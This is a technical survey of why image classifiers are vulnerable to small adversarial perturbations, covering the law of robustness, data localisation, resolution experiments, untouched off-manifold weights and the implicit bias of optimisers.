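The argument is easiest to see with random labels of +1 and −1. A function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, is nearly constant on most inputs, so it takes at least one of the two label values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n examples is then about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

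MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so n times d is 47 million. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the relevant dimension is probably between 15 and 150, which lowers the requirement to between 1 and 10 million parameters. They compare this with experiments by Madry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because the law concerns l2 changes and the experiments used l-infinity changes.

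A network well below the required size cannot fit the noise smoothly, whichever optimiser trains it. Above that size a smooth fit can exist. Bubeck and Sellke construct one with n(d + 1) parameters by placing a smooth bump at each training point, but the law does not guarantee that an optimiser will find such a function. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work by Bombari and colleagues on a type of model that stays fragile, by their measure, however many parameters it has.

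Even for a network that is too small, the law does not apply if the optimiser stops before fitting the noise. The law also concerns only the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with a tiny average squared slope, so the steep places may be rare. They suspect that a version of the law exists for noise-free labels, but say that it would have to account for the dynamics of the learning algorithm.

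The factor d comes from the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any bounded data and gets a lower bound of order √(n/p), without the d. Peter shows that the original rate still holds under somewhat weaker concentration and with examples that depend on one another. He also points to a counterpart for classifiers, from *The Price of Robustness*, in which the average distance to the decision boundary is at most of order p/(n√d), where p is the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers.

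### When classes occupy very little space

In *Adversarial examples might be avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked which data allow a robust classifier. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the classes are localised. A class is localised if nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume is at most a constant times exp(−a·d), for some rate a. (Pal and colleagues call this "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure.) Pal and colleagues proved that robustness requires at least one class to be localised, at a rate that depends on the size of the changes the classifier must resist. If the classes are sufficiently localised and well separated from one another, a robust classifier exists.

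The proof for the cube shows why localisation is necessary. For any class whose region fills at most half of the cube, the points that stay in the region under every root-mean-square change of size r have a volume of at most about exp(−πr²d). If the classifier resists such changes on most of the class, most of the class must fit into this volume, so the class is localised at a rate of πr². For faint changes the required rate is low. At r = 0.01 it is 0.0003, far below the rate of 0.1 for the slightly smaller box.

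The two concentric spheres are localised, since the surface of a sphere has no volume, and separated by a gap, yet the trained ReLU networks were still fragile. Localisation and separation remove the geometric obstacle to robustness, but the data and the training still determine which of the remaining solutions a network learns.

### Early measurements on small images

Researchers first tested these assumptions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) used samples to estimate how concentrated a distribution is. Its method searches a chosen family of sets for one that holds a given share of the data and grows least when everything within some distance is added. The study concluded that concentration of measure is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems should not make researchers give up on more robust classifiers.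 Because MNIST and CIFAR-10 consist of small images, the measurements could not show what happens as resolution rises.

Shafahi and colleagues artificially raised the resolution of MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Ordinarily trained networks became much easier to fool on the larger images, but the best achievable robustness does not get worse. They proved that if the sides of the images become b times as long, the l2 change that an ideal classifier can resist also becomes b times as large, so the root-mean-square change stays the same. Any classifier for small digits also works on enlarged ones if one first averages each block back into a single pixel, and averaging never increases the root-mean-square size of a change.

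The ordinary networks were therefore fragile on large digits because of how they were trained. Adversarially trained networks followed the theorem closely. The l2 change they resisted doubled when the images grew from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 pixels, and doubled again at 112 by 112. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier fits this pattern, since it also lost no robustness on enlarged digits.

A second comparison kept the dimension almost fixed. MNIST images enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072, and both tasks have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely and so lowers U. But they did not measure U, and the two tasks differ in other ways, such as how similar the classes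 look.

### The same photographs at four resolutions

Enlarged digits contain no detail that the small ones lack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large images and shrank them, so that the content stayed the same while the number of values grew from 12,288 at 64 by 64 pixels to 480,000 at 400 by 400. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
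- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by 10 AI image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made each one.

The study used four kinds of network, trained separately at each of four resolutions. Three were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet (MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50). The fourth was a small classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder that was kept fixed. Each kind came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that first clean up the image, either by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. That makes 64 networks for each collection of images and 192 across the three collections.

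They first measured how localised the classes are. For each class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and calculated the rate λ at which the box's volume, exp(−λd), shrinks with the dimension d. This requires more images than dimensions, so they worked at lower resolutions and created about 30,000 or more images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and otherwise altering the originals. The table gives the average λ for the classes and the λ for a box around the whole collection.

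| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, whole collection | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, whole collection | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, whole collection | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

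The classes are strongly localised, and more so at higher resolution. This is the opposite of what the cube theorem assumes, since U must be at least exp(λd). Even for the average VegSeed class at 32 by 32 pixels, the bound gives no information until the root-mean-square change reaches about 0.5. No pixel value is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so an attacker allowed a change that large could replace the picture with a flat grey square.

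Part of the increase in λ may come from the method. The number of images per class stays roughly the same while the number of dimensions rises from 3,072 to 27,648. When the number of images is close to the number of dimensions, a fitted box looks too thin in some directions by chance. For most classes, the images are also variations on only a few hundred originals.

Most of the localisation is common to the whole collection. On ResynthDB at 96 by 96 pixels, the average class has a rate of 2.70, compared with 2.46 for the whole collection. The classes are thin mainly because the collection is thin, for instance because neighbouring pixels are similar in all the images. Like the slightly smaller box, this shared thinness weakens the theorem without separating the classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure the separation, and they consider measuring it generally intractable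 for real images.

### Were the larger images easier to attack?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked every network by moving each image step by step along the gradient until its label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per value) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This distortion fell as resolution rose on all three collections, and they conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as dimension increases.

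They report only the mean squared error. Multiplying it by the number of values and taking the square root gives the total l2 distance, which the cube theorem limits. The table shows both for the most robust of the 16 networks at each resolution.

| Collection and measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, mean squared error (millionths) | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
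| VegSeed, total l2 distance | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, mean squared error (millionths) | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30, total l2 distance | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, mean squared error (millionths) | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB, total l2 distance | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The attacks needed a smaller change per pixel as resolution rose, but the total distance was larger at 400 by 400 than at 64 by 64 on every collection. On VegSeed, for example, the attacker needed a root-mean-square change of 6.6 brightness steps at the lowest resolution and 1.7 at the highest, while the total distance rose by more than half.

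The two theorems about the cube suggest two comparisons for these numbers. If U stayed fixed, the limit on the l2 distance would stay the same, and the mean squared error would fall by a factor of 39, the same factor by which the number of values grows. If the images were merely enlarged, as in the MNIST experiment, an ideal classifier would keep the same mean squared error, and its l2 distance would grow by a factor of 6.25. The measured results lie between these two cases, with the mean squared error falling by a factor of 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB.

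Results for the other networks were more mixed. On Food-30, the total distance was larger at the highest resolution than at the lowest for all 16 combinations of network and defence. On ResynthDB, it rose for every EfficientNet and CLIP network but fell for all four versions of ResNet-50 and three of the four versions of MobileNet, so attacks on those seven became easier by either measure.

The CLIP networks resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so their encoder receives the same number of values at every resolution. The mean squared error needed to fool the version with ordinary training on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the resolution rose. Because the encoder did not change, the fall must be due to the number of values that the attacker controls or the finer detail in the images.

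### Choosing the wrong label

A targeted attack is harder than the attacks so far because it must produce a particular wrong label, not just any. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to this case. If every label fills at least a fraction V of the cube, the attacker needs an extra l2 distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π), whatever the dimension. For 15 equally large regions, this is 0.93. As the dimension rises, the cube's diagonal grows and the extra change per pixel vanishes. The proof again assumes a bounded density, which the measured localisation contradicts.

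Averaged over the target labels, a targeted attack on VegSeed needed 3.8 times the mean squared error of an untargeted one at 64 by 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400 by 400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6. On ResynthDB it started at 3.5, dropped to 2.3 and ended at 3.9, perhaps because the distortions there are so small that the ratio is unreliable. The hardest target label on each collection needed between 3.0 and 6.5 times the untargeted error, so an attacker could reach every label with a moderate increase in error.

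The difference in mean squared error between the two kinds of attack shrank on all three collections. The difference in total l2 distance shrank only on VegSeed, from 2.7 to 2.3, and grew on the other two.

### A more robust classifier for the larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the networks. The averaging argument for enlarged digits helps narrow this down. A classifier for 256 by 256 images can average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to the most robust network for 64 by 64 images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared error of a change, so the combined classifier is at least as robust per pixel as the small network. It should withstand about 9 times the mean squared error that the best network trained at 256 by 256 withstood on VegSeed, about 4 times on Food-30 and about 11 times on ResynthDB.

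These factors are estimates, because the study shrank its images by interpolation instead of averaging blocks, and its attacks may have missed smaller changes. But the gaps are large, and they suggest that the larger images' higher dimension did not force the loss of robustness per pixel. More robust solutions were available at 256 by 256, but training did not find them.

The more robust solution would probably have been less accurate. The networks for small images were typically less accurate on unaltered pictures, so the networks for larger images seem to have gained accuracy from fine detail that an attacker can exploit with small changes. This would fit the results on ResynthDB, where mean squared error fell most steeply and where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest the classifier has to rely on weaker cues.

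The study's version of adversarial training may also have made the networks less robust than they could have been. It stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, so the networks trained on images just across the decision boundary and never on the strongest change within a fixed distance. The study also did not compare optimisers, so its results cannot show how much robustness a different training procedure would have added at the same accuracy.

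## Data on a low-dimensional surface, and the directions training leaves alone

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are so alike that a class fills only a small part of the space of possible images. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, idealised this by placing each class on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A surface with k independent directions in a space of d dimensions has codimension d − k. Each sphere in the experiments of Gilmer and colleagues had codimension 1, since a point can leave a sphere only by moving inwards or outwards, whereas a circle in the same 500 dimensions has codimension 499.

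A classifier that resists l2 changes of size ε must be right at every point within ε of each surface. These points form a tube with d dimensions, even though the surface has only k and the training examples all lie on it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that a classifier can therefore learn the surface perfectly and still be wrong just beside it, and that a higher codimension gives an attacker more directions to try.

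### Two circles among empty coordinates

The CIRCLES task has two classes, a circle of radius 1 and a concentric circle of radius 3. Both lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, and all other coordinates are zero. The best l2 boundary is at distance 1 from both circles, however many zero coordinates there are.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained a network with 100 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 random points from each circle, which cover the circles densely. They attacked it with one-step and multi-step gradient attacks and averaged the results over 20 training runs. Robustness fell steadily as they added empty coordinates.

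Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained these networks with Adam, then repeated the experiment with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same step size for every weight and computes each step from a batch of examples. Robustness fell under both, but the results varied much less under SGD. They attribute this difference to SGD's implicit bias. The comparison cannot confirm that explanation, because they also cut the SGD step size tenfold every 100 passes through the data and describe no such schedule for Adam.

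They also measured the angle between each attack's change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. The table shows how many changes to networks' inputs were within 10 degrees of those directions, for networks trained with SGD. The last column is the share expected for changes in random directions.

| Codimension | Attacks | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
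| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99% |

At low codimension, the attacks clearly tend to move off the circle. At codimension 500, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the circle, so the 93% is not evidence of that tendency.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example, classified almost all of the attacked points correctly at every codimension. Moving a point a distance h into the empty coordinates adds h² to its squared distance from every training example, so the closest example stays the same. According to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, the network was also large enough to represent a nearly perfect robust boundary. A robust solution was therefore possible despite the empty coordinates, and the network's fragility came from training.

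### Covering a tube with balls

Adversarial training asks a network to be right within a ball around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that these balls can miss nearly all of the tube. If n training points lie on a surface of k-dimensional volume V, balls of radius ε fill at most about

(2π/(d − k))^(k/2) · n · ε^k / V

of the tube, which tends to zero as the codimension grows.

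In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is close to its outer edge. Suppose the surface is flat and a point is at height h above it. The point is inside a ball only if some training example is within √(ε² − h²) of the spot directly below it, and this distance shrinks to zero as h approaches ε.

Their PLANES task consists of two parallel squares with sides of 20, a distance of 2 apart. The training set has 450 points, spaced so that every point of a square is within 1 of a training point. By their bound, balls of radius 1 around these points fill at most 0.7% of the tube in 502 dimensions. Adversarially trained networks still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and attacks found them at smaller distances as the codimension rose. Training on 6,498 points helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier using 450.

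Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also proved that on flat k-dimensional classes like these, a learner that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as nearest neighbour. For k = 20, that is about a thousand times as many. This learner's answers outside the balls can be arbitrary, but a real network extrapolates from the balls in some regular way. A flat boundary halfway between the squares is perfectly robust, so the uncovered volume makes fragile solutions possible but not inevitable.

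### No boundary suits every norm

The best boundary also depends on the norm. For the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, the best l2 boundary is 0.15 from both. The best l-infinity boundary is equally far from both spheres in the l-infinity norm. One can find a point on it by growing a cube outwards from the inner sphere until its corners touch the outer one, and then taking the cube's centre. Where a coordinate axis crosses the inner sphere, that centre is only 0.033 away, so an l2 attacker starting there needs to move less than a quarter as far as with the l2 boundary.

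Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that this l2 distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the radii stay fixed. They confirmed the trend by training networks to resist l-infinity changes and then attacking them with l2 changes. They concluded that, in general, no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms.

### Why an untrained network is already fragile

The CIRCLES data contain no information about what a network should do in the empty coordinates, so the network's behaviour there depends on its initial weights. These are usually random, and a network with random weights is fragile even before training.

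Consider a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The input has d coordinates of typical size 1, so its length is √d. Each first-layer weight is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, and each output weight is +1/√m or −1/√m at random.

Each hidden unit's weighted sum then has a typical size of 1. The units' contributions to the output have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves an output of about 0.7. The gradient of the output with respect to the input also has a length of about 0.7. A step of length 1 along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output, therefore brings the output to zero if the gradient stays roughly constant. For 3,072 coordinates, the input's length is 55, so the step is 1.8% of it. In general, the step is about 1/√d of the input's length, where d is the number of coordinates.

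As in the linear case, a change aligned with the gradient changes the output about √d times as much as random noise of the same length. The input itself affects a random network no differently from noise.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Shacham, 2020) proved that small ℓ² changes to the input flip the output of random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) removed this condition for networks with one hidden layer and showed that a single gradient step can flip the output. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to a large family of deeper networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) continues this work for convolutional networks.

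Against l-infinity attacks, the gradient's l1 norm matters instead. A gradient of length 0.7 spread evenly over d coordinates has an l1 norm of about 0.56·√d, so the attacker needs to change each coordinate by only about 1.3/√d. For 3,072 coordinates of typical size 1, that is about 0.02. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) proved that the l1 norm grows like √d for a wide range of architectures at the start of training.

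In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) point out that properties of random networks may disappear during training, but show that one part of the initial randomness survives.

### Which weights gradient descent can change

A first-layer unit with weights w depends on an input x only through the weighted sum w·x, so the gradient of the loss with respect to w is x multiplied by a number. That number depends on the label, the prediction and the later layers, and it is zero if the unit is inactive. The gradient over a batch is therefore a weighted sum of training inputs.

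Every step of gradient descent thus moves w within the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The component of w at right angles to this span never changes. This holds for any step size and batch size, and also for the first layer of a deeper fully connected network. (A convolutional layer applies the same weights to many patches of an image, so its gradients are weighted sums of patches.)

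On CIRCLES, the first-layer weights on the empty coordinates keep their random starting values throughout training. They do not affect the network's output on the circles, so they cause no training or test errors. But an attacker who moves a point along the empty coordinates can exploit all of these weights at once.

In the linear model with a single training example, input (2, 1) and target 5, gradient descent from (−1, 2) ended at (1, 3). The starting weights are at right angles to the training input, so the final weights are the smallest l2 fit, (2, 1), plus the unchanged (−1, 2). This leftover component reduces the l2 radius from 2.24 to 1.58 without affecting the training error.

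Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, can leave the span. Sign gradient descent, the simplest stand-in for them, uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient. It turns a step along (2, 1) into a step along (1, 1), which is not a multiple of the training input. Starting from (0, 0), small sign steps end at (1.67, 1.67), whereas gradient descent ends at (2, 1). The difference, (−0.33, 0.67), is at right angles to the data and comes entirely from the rescaling.

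Rescaling can also reduce a leftover. Sign steps from (−1, 2) end at (0.67, 3.67), where the leftover is a third larger, while sign steps from (1, −2) end at (2.67, −0.33), where it is a third smaller. So whether adaptive methods find more or less robust solutions depends on the task.

On CIRCLES, the weights on the empty coordinates have gradients of exactly zero, which stay zero when Adam rescales them. Adam therefore leaves these weights unchanged, as SGD does, which may be why robustness fell under both. Melamed and colleagues proved that tilting the plane of the circles relative to the coordinate axes would make no difference to gradient descent, on average over its random starting weights. But if the plane were tilted, Adam could move weights off it.

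### How far the leftover weights get an attacker

Melamed and colleagues assume that all data lie on a flat subspace of codimension c. Their network has one hidden layer of m units and starts with random weights like those above. Gradient descent or SGD trains the first layer for any number of steps, while the output weights stay fixed.

Their theorems imply that when half of the hidden units are active at an input on the subspace, the part of the gradient perpendicular to the subspace has, with high probability, a length between 0.5·√(c/d) and √(c/d). Training affects this part only by changing which units are active.

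A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the gradient may change along the way. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that some change at right angles to the data flips the prediction, and that its length is at most

11.3 · |N(x)| · (m/a) · √(d/c).

N(x) is the network's output for the input x, and a is the number of active units whose output weights have the opposite sign to N(x). The change has the same direction for all inputs with the same predicted class, and only its length varies. An attacker who knows the initial weights can work out the direction without seeing the trained network.

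A larger output makes the required change longer, but the logistic loss does little to raise outputs that are already large and correct. Once an example has an output of 5 on the correct side, its gradient is below 1% of the maximum. Melamed and colleagues estimate that the smallest correct output in the training set is at most on the order of (log d)², while a typical input has length √d. For such inputs, the ratio of the required change to the input's length approaches zero as d grows.

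The flipping theorem barely applies to networks of realistic size. It requires c to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which limits a network with 3,072 inputs to 8 hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a technical limitation of their proof, and their bounds on the gradient don't require it. If the output is 5, nearly all directions are empty and the gradient stays roughly constant, those bounds suggest that an input change of length 5 to 10 would flip the output, compared with an input length of 55.

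The codimension enters these formulas only through the ratio c/d. Once most directions are empty, adding more hardly changes the size of the required perturbation, because the standard starting variance of 1/d falls as d rises. With a fixed starting variance, the gradient at right angles to the data would grow like √c.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The leftover gradient comes from the starting weights, so making those weights smaller reduces it. If they have standard deviation β and half of the units are active, the gradient at right angles to the data is at most about β·√c. Melamed and colleagues suggest lowering β from 1/√d to 1/(d√2), which makes it 78 times smaller for inputs with d = 3,072 coordinates. An attacker would then need a change comparable in length to the input to flip an output of about 1.

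An l2 penalty on the weights (weight decay) has a similar effect. At every step it removes a small fraction of each weight. The data's gradients can restore the component within the span but not the leftover, so after T steps with step size η and penalty strength λ, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of the leftover remains. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking the leftover 78-fold takes about 87,000 steps, or about 220 passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in batches of 128.

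Adam could remove the leftover much faster if the penalty is part of the loss and some coordinates are exactly zero in the data. The gradient for the weights on those coordinates then comes entirely from the penalty, and Adam's rescaling makes up for the gradient's small size.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network trained on MNIST digits, which they had projected onto their 32 main directions of variation. Dividing the first layer's starting weights by a larger factor increased the distance to the boundary for unrestricted attacks and for attacks at right angles to the data, but made almost no difference for attacks that stayed within the 32 directions.

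### Padded digits and larger photographs

In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) object that this mechanism depends on stopping early. With the logistic loss, the weights within the data's span can keep growing as training continues, while the leftover stays the same size, so its share of the weights tends to zero. They accept that the leftover matters in practice, since all training is finite, but doubt that it is the main cause.

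In their own model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a small random offset in all coordinates, including those that carry no signal. The offset identifies the cluster, so the network learns to put weight on it even when trained to convergence. They proved that such a network labels typical new points correctly but still has adversarial examples off the surface. As the number of extra dimensions grows, their bound on the l2 change an attacker needs falls and then levels off. The l-infinity bound tends to zero because the attacker can spread the change over more coordinates.

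In their simulations of this model, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. This is compatible with the findings of Melamed and colleagues. If the extra directions are exactly empty, the fragility comes from the starting weights, and shrinking them removes it. But if those directions contain slight accidental differences between clusters, the network learns to rely on these differences during training.

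Haldar and colleagues also tested real images by adding grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the ambient dimension without adding information. As the border widened, the l2 change needed to fool a convolutional network fell and then levelled off. This matches their theory, although the argument about untouched weights does not apply directly to a convolutional first layer, which uses the same weights at the border and in the middle.

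In a test on photographs, networks learned to tell dogs from churches at 64 by 64, 128 by 128 and 320 by 320 pixels. The number of values per image rose from 12,288 to 307,200, but one estimate of the intrinsic dimension rose only from 29 to 31. All the networks were about 99% accurate, but those for larger images were easier to fool with l-infinity attacks.

The same l-infinity limit allows an l2 change five times as large at the highest resolution as at the lowest, which explains at least part of the difference. The extra pixels did not make the decline inevitable, since a network could first average them into blocks.

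### Images lie only near a surface

The result about untouched weights applies only to directions in which the data do not vary at all, and photographs have few of these. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 for the same share in MNIST. The other 5% lies in the remaining directions, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are more than enough to span all 3,072 of its dimensions. Gradient descent on a fully connected network can then change the weights in every direction.

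Curvature also matters, because the span of the training inputs, not the dimension of the surface, determines which directions training leaves alone. A curve has one dimension, but it can wind through the space so that its points span all d dimensions. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem.

When data lie only approximately on a flat surface, gradient descent still changes the weights in low-variance directions, but slowly. For a linear model with squared error, each step multiplies the remaining error in a direction of variance v by 1 − ηv. The step size η can be at most about 2 divided by the largest variance, or training diverges. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the largest variance therefore takes roughly ten thousand times as many steps to learn as the direction with the largest.

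*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for logistic regression and for a two-layer linear network. Its example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but a few overlap, and only the presence of a beak distinguishes those. Gradient descent learns quickly from wing length and slowly from the beak, so it can reach a low loss while its decision boundary is still close to many examples. If wing length alone separated the classes, learning slowly from the beak would do no harm.

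Haldar and colleagues cite studies in which projecting images onto their main directions of variation did not improve robustness as expected. This would count against the approach if unused dimensions were the only problem, because removing them should then make networks robust. But they argue that the remaining directions still differ in variance, and that those along which training is slow still leave networks vulnerable.

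They tested the idea by training ordinary convolutional networks for far longer than usual. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but measured robust accuracy kept rising for most of 1,000 passes. It rose faster when they combined Adam with K-FAC, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes longer steps in flat directions. Networks with batch normalisation showed no improvement.

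Gains this large are hard to believe until they have been tested with more attacks. Haldar and colleagues report about 80% robust accuracy on MNIST against l-infinity changes of 0.3, where Madry and colleagues had found 3.5% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 they report about 60% against changes of 8/255, above the 47% they cite for an adversarially trained network. They measured robustness with a single gradient-based attack. Very long training can make a network so confident that the gradient of its loss is too small for such an attack to use. The attack then fails on inputs where another attack might succeed.

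### Attacks that stay on the surface

Inputs that stay on the data surface can also fool a network. In the two-spheres experiment, attacks confined to the inner sphere still found errors, only about twice as far away as those found by attacks that could leave it. Removing the network's off-surface weakness would therefore not have made it robust.

Haldar and colleagues prove bounds for changes along the surface and off it. For l2 attacks, the two bounds are of similar size, so extra dimensions do not greatly reduce the total length of off-surface attacks. For l-infinity attacks, only the off-surface bound tends to zero. In their simulations, unrestricted attacks relied less on changes along the surface as the ambient dimension rose.

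Haldar and colleagues expect a change along the surface to be one that a person would also notice, such as redrawing part of a 5 until it resembles a 3. That is plausible when a network has learned the surface well, because its boundary there is close to the true one. But the expectation can fail even when a network makes no errors on random test points. In the spheres experiment, such a network mislabelled altered points that were still on the inner sphere and so still belonged to the inner class.

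## A regression problem whose robustness depends on the optimiser

In the circles experiment, robustness fell under both SGD and Adam, so the experiment showed little about how much the choice of optimiser matters. For a linear model, one can calculate exactly which solution each optimiser reaches and how large a change that solution withstands.

### Which optimiser suits which attack

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method changes the weights in the way that lowers the loss fastest for a change of a given size, but the methods measure size in different norms:

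- In the l2 norm, the best change follows the gradient downhill, which is ordinary gradient descent.
- In the l-infinity norm, moving every weight by some amount costs no more than moving a single weight by that amount. The best change therefore moves them all equally, which is sign gradient descent.
- In the l1 norm, the costs of moving different weights add up, so it is best to move only the weight with the largest gradient. This is greedy coordinate descent.

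Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, worked out what this means for robustness. They start from a theorem of Gunasekar and colleagues that, on linearly separable data, steepest descent in a given norm turns the weights towards the max-margin solution in that norm. This solution has the smallest weights, in that norm, of all linear classifiers that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. By the dual-norm formula, it also maximises the robustness radius of the training example closest to the boundary, provided the attack is measured in the dual norm.

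| Optimiser | Norm of the weights it keeps small | Attacks it resists best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | l2 | l2 |
| Sign gradient descent | l-infinity | l1 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | l1 | l-infinity |

The theorem uses the exponential loss, which is exp(−m) for an example with a score of m on the correct side. As training continues, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples with the lowest scores. Each step raises those scores as much as possible for a step of its size, so the lowest score ends up as large as it can be for weights of that norm.

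The rule also holds only if the step sizes stay below a known bound, and the model has no constant term unless one adds a constant coordinate to every input. The result describes the direction that the weights approach as training continues indefinitely, and its guarantee covers the training examples but not new inputs.

Faghri and colleagues note that regression is harder to characterise than classification because the solution depends on the starting point. What remains of the starting weights after training still influences the solution in regression, whereas in classification that influence fades as the other weights grow.

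### One input, three solutions

Suppose a linear model must output 1 for a single input, (10, 1, …, 1), which has one large coordinate and 100 small ones. All the weights start at zero. Gradient descent keeps the weights in proportion to the input and ends with 0.05 on the large coordinate and 0.005 on each small one. Sign descent gives all 101 coordinates the same weight, 1/110. Coordinate descent changes only the weight on the large coordinate, which ends at 0.1.

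All three solutions fit the example perfectly. The table shows the smallest change to the input that takes the output from 1 to 0.

| Optimiser | l-infinity size | l2 size | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1.82 | 14.1 | 20 |
| Sign descent | 1.09 | 10.95 | 110 |
| Coordinate descent | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each optimiser is best against one kind of attack, as the rule predicts. Sign descent does well against l1 attacks because changing any one coordinate helps the attacker no more than changing any other. It does badly against l-infinity attacks for the same reason, since the attacker can change all 101 coordinates at once.

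The number of small coordinates affects how much the choice matters. These are the l-infinity sizes for the same problem with fewer or more of them:

| Small coordinates | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | 1.82 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.82 | 1.09 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 10 |

Under gradient descent, the large coordinate contributes 91% of the output when there are 10 small coordinates, but the small ones contribute 99% when there are 10,000. A change of 1 to each small coordinate then erases their whole contribution. Coordinate descent gives the small coordinates no weight, so the same change does not affect its output.

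As the number of dimensions increases, sign descent's advantage over coordinate descent against l1 attacks grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of about 1,000. Gradient descent's advantage over coordinate descent against l2 attacks grows from 5% to a factor of 10. However, the gap between gradient descent and sign descent nearly disappears for both l2 and l-infinity attacks, because the many small coordinates dominate both solutions.

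Faghri and colleagues found a similar pattern on artificial separable data with more coordinates than examples. For each of the three attack norms, one optimiser produced the most robust classifier, and the gaps between optimisers widened as the ratio of coordinates to examples rose.

### Other ways to reach the same solution

Most research on image attacks uses the l-infinity norm, for which the matching optimiser is coordinate descent. This method updates one weight at a time, so it is very slow for large models. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) gives this as one reason for using sign descent in its experiments instead.

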